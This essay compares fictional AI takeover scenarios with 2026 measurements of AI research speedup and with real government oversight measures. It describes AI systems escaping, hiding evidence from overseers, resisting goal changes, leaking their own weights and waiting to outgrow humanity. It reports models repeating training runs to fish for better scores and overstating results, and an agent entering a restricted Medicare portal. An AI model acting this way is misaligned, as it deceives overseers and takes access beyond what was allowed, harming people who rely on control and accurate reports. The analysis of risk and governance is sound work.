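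When the AI Futures Project replaced its model, the forecast date for fully automated coding moved about three to five years later. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point. The compressed timeline therefore first needed correcting in the period before the intelligence explosion, which is also the part that people can check against measurements of real research.

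### Outgrowing humanity

A superintelligence that exists only in datacentres is vulnerable if people turn against it. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons. A delay of a few years hardly matters to a system that expects to spend the rest of time expanding into space, so Agent-5 waits until its own economy has outgrown everyone else's.

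In the first half of 2028, the copies of Agent-5 think about 200 times faster than people, so they do a century's worth of thinking in six months. Building is slower because people still have to install the machines in Agent-5's factories, following instructions it gives them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

Kokotajlo and colleagues model the robot build-up on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They assume that superintelligent management makes the conversion about five times faster. The converted factories produce robots, which help build better factories, which produce better robots. By the end of 2028 the robot economy makes a million robots a month. On its own it would double in about a year, but it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double.

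They use Tesla's factory in Shanghai as a reference point for the one-year figure. It makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes, and they estimate that the factory weighs well under a million tonnes. So it produces its own weight in less than a year. This shows that heavy industry can move a lot of material quickly. But a car factory doesn't make the presses and robot arms it is built from, and it buys steel and electronics from suppliers who would have to double too.

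Kokotajlo and colleagues say that economic growth in the story speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which shortens the doubling time to about eight months. At that rate, the robot economy would double three times between mid-2028 and mid-2030, growing eightfold. To match the human economy by the end, it would have to start at about an eighth of the human economy's size, far more than a few experimental plants could provide. The story therefore relies mostly on converting existing factories and on trade, both of which depend on people cooperating.

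### Weakening humanity first

An AI can also get ahead by reducing everyone else's output. U3's takeover fits into two years only because the war and the pandemic do this. The machine-written abstract of Clymer's story contains no figures, but an invented example shows how much time this could save. Suppose U3's hidden bases produce a thousandth of what the rest of the world does. They would need about ten doublings to catch up. If disaster destroyed 99% of the rest of the world's output, they would need between three and four. At one doubling a year, that would save more than six years.

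However, U3 destroys its own suppliers. The robot economy in *AI 2027* at first depends on shipments from the human economy and on old equipment it can take apart. After a collapse, U3's bases would have to make their own electricity, spare parts and eventually chips, or rely on stockpiles and salvage. The AIs in *AI 2027* can wait until they no longer need those supplies, but U3 has to become self-sufficient much sooner, and in secret. Its bases and human recruits are the right sort of preparation, but if they fell short, U3 could run out of parts after winning its war.

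Fast progress in AI research doesn't guarantee fast progress in other fields. Forethought expects the most acceleration in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. A story with U3's timetable needs rapid progress in some of those slower fields too.

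### Other ways to save time

The simplest device is to start in the present, so that the two years cover only the last stretch of a much longer build-up. Clymer's story opens with models that can already operate a computer. In Mukobi's story, Browning tells Yarden about several years of groundwork done before the story starts. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has already spent $100 billion on its datacentres by late 2025.

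Starting with the datacentres in place also keeps construction out of the research stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no increase in the computing power used for training after March 2027. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. Construction returns in 2028 with the robot factories, and by then the American and Chinese governments have set up special zones where they waive the red tape.

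Training runs are harder to avoid. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train, and at a multiplier of 50 OpenBrain would otherwise make almost three years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time. The company reduces the problem by updating its models almost continuously instead of starting from scratch, and Agent-2, for example, gets new weights every day.

The story shows the AIs' successes, including two major breakthroughs in March 2027, but most failed experiments happen out of the reader's view. When human researchers at OpenBrain suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. In their forecast, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would need new science as well as more engineering. In that case, people alone might take two to fifteen years to get there.

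Secrecy also saves time, because OpenBrain can skip the months of testing that usually come before a release. The company keeps Agent-2 to itself, and apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do. Outsiders can't object because they don't know about the system. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project points out that the public is already months behind, and a few months will mean a huge difference in ability once AI automates the research. At a multiplier of 50, a two-month delay hides more than eight years of algorithmic progress.

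Institutions are hard to fit into the shorter timeline because they don't speed up with the research. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration to people being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At fiftyfold, they would be awake for about 20 minutes. At the tenfold pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Procedure causes delays even in an emergency. In the COVID-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

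*AI 2027* applies this kind of delay unevenly. Congress and the courts are too slow to stop OpenBrain, but most of its staff get security clearances within two months, and the robot factories get their special economic zones as soon as they need them. The arms race with China gives officials a motive to hurry, but the notice periods and permit queues that keep a regulator from acting in time would normally delay a robot factory's grid connection too.

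## Is research really speeding up that much?

### Checking the dates

In the oldest of the five stories, ALICE escapes in December 2024, which didn't happen. Mukobi's revised guess of about three years would put the escape around the end of 2026. The story's earlier steps also came too soon. In it, AI has doubled DeepMind's pace by August 2024, but models from early 2025 still slowed experienced programmers down, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and only later ones sped them up.

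Clymer's story ends around early 2027, long after U3 has automated its developer's research. In October 2026, AI at Anthropic could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers there saw signs that it might soon, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To match the story's timeline, a real system would have to automate that research and then take over the world within a few months, by spring 2027.

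*AI 2027* has done better at predicting the speedup. In its scenario, AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. That April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that real coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

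The scenario has AI starting to take junior programmers' jobs in late 2026, which is harder to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But a company can hire fewer junior programmers even if AI falls short of that standard, so this result is only weak evidence against the scenario.

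### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the research stage is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

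The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

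The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the result to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Judgments about the pace of research also depend on which models outsiders can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos model being a single jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. He thinks the models Anthropic was still keeping private make that explanation untenable. This is a mild version of the secrecy in *AI 2027*, where the public is months behind.

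METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. Readers can check the arithmetic on the test scores, but they can't check most of METR's explanation.

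Anthropic's own figures support this. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

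### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI progress as a whole doubles, the people doing the research must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to find out how much more. Cotra works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

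1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so that research output is the square root of labour times computing power. With computing power on its old trend, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
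3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Cotra compares the result to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine colleagues wouldn't have the same effect, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar speedup of about 12 times.

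Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR but now doubts both figures. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the computing power that Anthropic spends on experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling this experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

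The polls are weak evidence too. Staff answered them by clicking emoji in a chat program, and people remember the times AI saved them a week of work better than the times it didn't. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT 5.2. Tadepalli translates this into a speedup of about 1.3x.

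That figure is probably lower than the total effect of AI, because it measures the gain over an older AI rather than over working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR trial, made a similar comparison. Researchers spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. The task was narrow and easy to score, which suits AI.

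Neither result rules out a tenfold gain over working with no AI, but neither comes close to showing one. The evidence for the doubling is stronger than that for any particular estimate of how much AI helps each researcher.

### What happens when AI works alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method from scratch. Epoch AI chose a technique that human researchers had recently devised, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the paper on that technique 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

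On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. The technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't improve performance, according to Owen and Bye. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This behaviour itself adds work, because a person then has to check everything the AI reports.

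Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, so the test now measured whether they could carry out its idea rather than invent it. They did better but still fell short.

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). The original authors reviewed both sets of results and rejected them.

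The agents had ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course. When their own automated reviews found a flaw, they added a caveat instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

These studies are small. Epoch used one technique, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. The reviewers in the Kirgis study knew that an AI had written the answers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledged that its leaders were already known for doubting an intelligence explosion. Stronger models have appeared since.

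Even so, the failures fit METR's findings well. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and judge the results, while AI does more and more of the work in between. This division of work can double the pace of progress on tasks with clear answers. The 50-fold pace in *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4, which is better than any human at the part of research these agents did worst.

### A most likely year and a median year

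*AI 2027*'s authors were not confident about 2027, though the title led many people to think they were. In January 2026 they published a correction to media reports about their forecasts. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises it. People mostly confuse two ways of naming a year.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The remaining 45% is spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance that the AI arrives by the end of that year is only 30%. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%.

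Someone with these beliefs could write an honest story set in 2027 and still bet that its events won't happen that year. If they don't, that alone won't show that the forecast was bad. But the critics are right that a vivid story about one year, with that year as its title, invites readers to treat it as a prediction.

The forecasts have also shifted both ways: the new model of December 2025 moved full coding automation several years later, and the evidence of 2026 then moved the dates earlier again. The rows in the table use different milestones, so they show when opinions changed better than they show by how much. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that it would rather keep than its whole research staff.

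| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | Most likely in 2027, with somewhat later medians |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

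In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident because their methods had improved. Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. They took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate, which is about 80% of the measured acceleration. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

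They then tried several ways of extending the new trend. The simplest assumed that progress would stay at its recent pace, which would produce a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the speedups that staff reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

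Most of these methods start from the same few figures about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team also couldn't settle on why its model had been so wrong in August, which is a reason to be careful with the same model in November.

Other people have also moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These dates are much earlier than 2047, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

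Evidence that the survey's respondents couldn't have had explains only part of that gap, because METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and many people with later dates expect the delay to come afterwards. An AI could be a superb AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to become a good surgeon or diplomat. Tadepalli points out that nothing in METR's report should change the mind of someone who believes this.

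### Can the loop sustain itself on the same chips?

A doubling is most alarming if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues get a similar answer from a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, provided that software progress can sustain the acceleration without more hardware.

As in Lifland's newer model, the loop accelerates only if each software gain speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next gain. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers, but the next tenfold gain takes five times as much research as the last. If research speed depends only on the number of researchers and rises in proportion to it, the next gain takes half as long and the loop accelerates.

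If experiments count too, with Cotra's equal weights, and the number of chips stays fixed, ten times as many researchers produce only about 3.2 times as much research, roughly the square root of ten. The job is still five times as big, so each gain takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before, and the loop slows down. The only change from the earlier calculation is the role of computing power.

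There are good replies to this. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps less if findings from small experiments don't carry over to the largest models, because the experiments then have to grow with the models. An AI with better judgement could also choose more informative experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rely mainly on this gain. Finally, real companies keep buying chips, but that reply doesn't apply to the crucial nine months in *AI 2027*, when the scenario holds training compute fixed.

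The limit could also be stricter than the equal-weights formula suggests, because the formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, no amount of thinking can make research more than four times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues expect bottlenecks of this kind, and warn that some may stay invisible until AI removes earlier ones. For example, hardly anyone worried about the electricity supply to datacentres a few years ago.

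Nobody has the data to choose confidently between these pictures. Ho and Whitfill, who work with Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, among other things. Still, a year without a bottleneck would be enough to cover the research stage of a two-year story.

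### From two to fifty

METR's twofold speedup is for overall progress, while the story's 50-fold speedup is for algorithms alone and would make overall progress about 25 times as fast. On Cotra's estimate, METR's figure corresponds to algorithms improving two or three times as fast, which is much closer to OpenBrain's fourfold speedup in March 2027 than to its 50-fold speedup in September.

If research stayed at the measured three times the human pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years of research would take almost 40 years, far too long for the plot. A two-year story therefore needs research to keep accelerating quickly. Going from 3 to 50 times the human pace between October 2026 and September 2027 would take about four doublings, or one every two to three months.

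The speedup itself may be growing quickly. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI progress was 1.2 times as fast as the old pace in May 2026, compared with 1.7 times in November. The part above the old pace would then have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If that continued, overall progress would reach 25 times the old pace around April 2028, seven months later than in the story, a delay that would barely change the plot. However, two points are very weak evidence of a trend, especially when one is an assumption, and a bottleneck in experiments could end the growth at any time.

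The doubling is good evidence that the feedback loop I. J. Good described has started at one company, at least for work with clear answers. In August 2026, forecasters who took such stories seriously thought this was unlikely to happen so soon. The doubling is not evidence about the second stage of the stories, in which an AI has to build factories and robots, or about whether people would let it.

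## What governments do in the stories

Each of these plots would end early if a government switched the AI off in time, so the author has to explain what presidents, legislators and intelligence agencies are doing meanwhile. In Mukobi's story, the government acts too late. In *AI 2027*, the company wins the government over, and later the AI does too. In Veld's story, the government makes a sound decision fairly quickly, but the AI outmanoeuvres it.

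### A federal institute in its first week

The president in Mukobi's story responds to ALICE's escape by creating a new institute inside the Department of Homeland Security. The institute is at work within weeks, whereas Congress took fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to create the real department. The institute's director has a doctorate in machine learning and has read all 118 pages of Browning's report.

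By the summer of 2024 in Browning's month-by-month account, the public knows roughly what OpenAI is building from leaked memos and talk among scientists, and governments have been thinking seriously about AI for most of a year. Yet the account includes no official attempt to restrain any company before ALICE escapes in late December. After the escape, officials can't establish where ALICE is running because they have no working system for tracking who uses large amounts of computing power.

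### Six votes to four

The government in *AI 2027* has far more warning. In February 2027, OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI safety institute on Agent-2. OpenBrain does this because the executive branch is by then practically the only body that could stop the company, and might be displeased to find out some other way. Officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo with options that range from changing nothing to nationalising OpenBrain. The president listens to advisers from the tech industry, who warn against nationalisation, and settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract.

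Over the next six months, the government mostly works to protect the company's secrets. It adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, wiretaps employees and requires them to have security clearances. Employees who sympathise with AI safety are also pushed out during the clearance process, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. They are the employees most likely to have warned officials about Agent-4.

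In August, the president, used to flatterers who later betray him, asks whether the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. A small group of officials also plans for a rogue AI, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where somebody detects suspicious activity.

Then the safety researchers' memo leaks. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. The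 committee votes 6–4 to continue. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how the government's members voted. Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system, which exists for cases like this.

After the vote, Agent-5 manages the committee easily because the members have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. It knows what evidence would make them slow down or stop and ensures that they never see it, while quickly producing evidence that reassures them. By early 2028, losing Agent-5 would feel to most senior officials like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. In mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

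### A president who gives the order

Veld's government has more evidence of danger, because a NeuroMorph model has already killed four hospital patients. Congress responds with a law that makes AI companies give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security testing. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, and the White House puts more federal staff into oversight jobs at each company.

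When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the president orders tests, which show within weeks that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. If it is, further training probably won't fix it, because it could keep its goals from being changed. The president tells OpenBrain to shut down every running copy.

That order covers only the copies the US government knows about. China has a stolen copy, and although the Chinese government also freezes Agent-4 soon afterwards, other copies have already spread to more countries. Agent-4 then makes its weights public, so that any government with enough computers can run it. The United States threatens to expel the diplomats and restrict the trade of any country that does so. It offers cooperative countries a share of a fund containing 15% of America's AI computing power if they let American inspectors check their large datacentres. More than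 a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4, and the crisis ends in a treaty rather than a shutdown.

The two presidents read nearly the same memo about nearly the same AI but make different decisions. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, Veld attributes much of the difference to what the public has already seen. The companies in his scenario compete for customers, so they release powerful models early, and by October people have lived through mass job losses as well as the hospital deaths. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has less competition and keeps its best models to itself. Veld's explanation is plausible, but he also assumed from the start that the government would be somewhat more competent, so we can't tell from his scenario how much the early releases contributed.

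The machine-written abstract of Clymer's story contains much less about governments. It mentions no official who learns of the danger and no attempt to shut the AI down, and governments appear mainly as casualties of the war and the pandemic. The full story may well include scenes in Washington that the abstract leaves out.

### The argument behind the plots

Taken together, the stories suggest an argument about why governments would fail:

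1. Officials don't know what the most advanced systems can do, or what is wrong with them.
2. By the time they find out, they have little time left.
3. They fear that stopping would lose a race.
4. They depend on the company that builds the AI, and later on the AI itself.

The governments therefore let the AI run until they can no longer switch it off. A plot doesn't need all four premises to reach this outcome. Mukobi relies on the first two, while the committee in *AI 2027* has heard the evidence and is swayed mostly by the third and fourth. The premises don't guarantee the outcome either, since four members of that committee face the same pressures and vote to stop. Events in 2026 provide a partial test of each premise.

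### What officials get to know

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the model entered the portal, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

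Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the agency heard of it. He said nobody believed at that stage that the model had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

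The case supports the first premise, since an AI got into a government's own system and the government learned of it from the company. But it is very different from a takeover story, because the direct harm seems to have been small and OpenAI eventually disclosed the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), emails and text messages also show delays and worries in Canberra, so the company may not have been the only source of delay.

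Two American states have passed laws that could shorten such gaps. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027. But these reports go to state officials, so neither law guarantees that a foreign government is told. A breach that injures nobody may not count as critical. The deadlines also run only from when the developer learns of the incident, so they are little help against an AI that hides what it does.

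An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the review can last up to a month (Newsday, 2026).

*AI 2027* shows a weakness in reviews that depend on release. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside customers. It keeps Agent-3 in-house, so the institute isn't told about it. The American order could leave the same gap. Agent-4 does all its damage inside OpenBrain, so a review triggered by a company's preparations to release a model would never have started.

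The public knows even less. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing these models, partly because Congress was considering its own legislation and needed to see it. Without access to the framework, legislators would struggle to see what it leaves out.

### How much time they have

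The officials in *AI 2027* have more time than they feel they do. Eight months pass between OpenBrain's first briefing and the committee's vote, and from the start the president has the option of nationalising the company. The officials spend most of those months on security. Lack of time better explains what the government does in Mukobi's story, at least after the escape.

Real presidents can also move quickly when an action needs only their signature. Politico published a draft of the June order on 22 May, and Trump signed a revised version eleven days later. Measures that require companies to hire people, agree on standards and inspect systems take longer, as with the White House's main AI agreement of 2026.

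On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, made clear. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They accepted four commitments without dates, and the dates followed only after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

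| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have basic standards ready for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

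The companies therefore have 93 days from signing the accord to hire an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. That is fast for ordinary regulation, but in *AI 2027* about the same amount of time passes between the arrival of Agent-4 and the last month in which people could plausibly regain control. At its September pace, OpenBrain would make almost 13 years of algorithmic progress in 93 days.

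The second premise holds for audits, standards and laws if research accelerates as much as the story assumes, but it doesn't hold for a shutdown order. Veld's president needs only a few weeks to order one, most of them for tests, and could have acted sooner on weaker evidence.

### Races and favours

Newsday reported that before the June order, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. The White House's fact sheet on the final version, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives keeping the United States ahead in AI as one of the order's purposes.

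Industry resistance may also have contributed to the postponement. The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant who blamed the delay on opposition from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company that dislikes a rule has good reason to warn that it will help a rival country.

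In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when the committee votes, so a 90-day halt would use up more than the whole lead, while a 30-day halt would use up about half. But the real order delays only the release of a model, and a company can continue its research during the review. Officials who see AI development as a race could therefore have kept the 90-day period and given up less of the lead than a 90-day halt would.

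The government's dependence on the companies is clearer in the accord, which leaves each company to set up its own safety team, hire its own auditor and convene a committee of its board. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord resembles the arrangement in *AI 2027*, where the government's authority over OpenBrain comes largely from a contract.

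Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also welcomed the June order. Their approval could mean that the order is well designed or that it requires little of them. Fortune also reported that Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and had just admitted another 150 organisations. These limits were stricter than the voluntary order required, but Anthropic set them itself.

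Governments still have power. The president in *AI 2027* could nationalise OpenBrain in February. The president in Veld's story uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing capacity to a competitor. In the real world, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Officials might hesitate to use such powers because of this dependence, particularly if the only people who can explain the system to them work for the company that sells it.

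The accord would probably improve what officials know. One planned set of controls is meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase fairly describes the Medicare breach. However, OpenBrain's own safety team already finds the problem but lacks the power to stop Agent-4 when the people in charge disagree. An outside auditor would face the same difficulty unless someone had agreed beforehand to act on the audit.

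### Pulling the plug

One reader of Mukobi's story asked why nobody shut ALICE down. The reader suggested that it might be able to run on ordinary datacentres, or that closing the specialised ones might have taken more political will than the government had.

Another reader replied that ALICE had probably recruited enough people to break the state's monopoly on force in many places. This reader thought quick, decisive action could have worked, but the authorities gave ALICE time. That explanation fits the riots and threats in the story. The reader also concedes the objection for the first few days, when officials might have contained the damage if they had known where to look.

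A different reply was that ALICE could survive on a very large number of ordinary devices, so shutting down big computing centres would miss most of its copies. Running a model does take much less computing power than training one. But Browning says ALICE needs more computers to keep improving itself reliably. Even if closing the largest datacentres couldn't get rid of ALICE, it might therefore slow it down and give Yarden's institute the time it most needs.

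The cleverest reply was that no such opportunity would ever arise, because an AI smart enough to escape would foresee a shutdown and cooperate until one couldn't hurt it. This makes sense, but it counts against Mukobi's plot, in which ALICE attracts attention with frauds and attacks while it still lacks money, materials and computers. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* behaves much more like the AI this reader described, and waits because people could probably still switch it off.

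An AI that waits also risks someone finding evidence against it before it acts. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets caught before it has made itself safe from a shutdown, and in Veld's scenario it gets caught only just after its weights reach China. Once it is caught, whether a shutdown works depends on what officials are prepared to do with incomplete evidence.

Another of Mukobi's readers pointed out that a president might take extreme measures against an AI that had provably gone rogue and done serious harm, but by then it would almost certainly be too late. It is less clear whether the same president would act on a suspicion. The Oversight Committee doesn't act on its suspicion, while Veld's president acts on a finding of "more likely than not". If either government had decided in advance how much evidence would trigger a pause, it would have had one less thing to argue about in October, and OpenBrain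 would have had less chance to negotiate.

A shutdown switch also works only on machines its owner can find. Veld's shutdown fails because nobody in Washington has noticed the theft. A government preparing for this kind of scenario would need to invest in detecting stolen weights and hidden copies, as well as in the emergency shutdown that OpenBrain and the White House agree on in August.

### Bit players or too competent?

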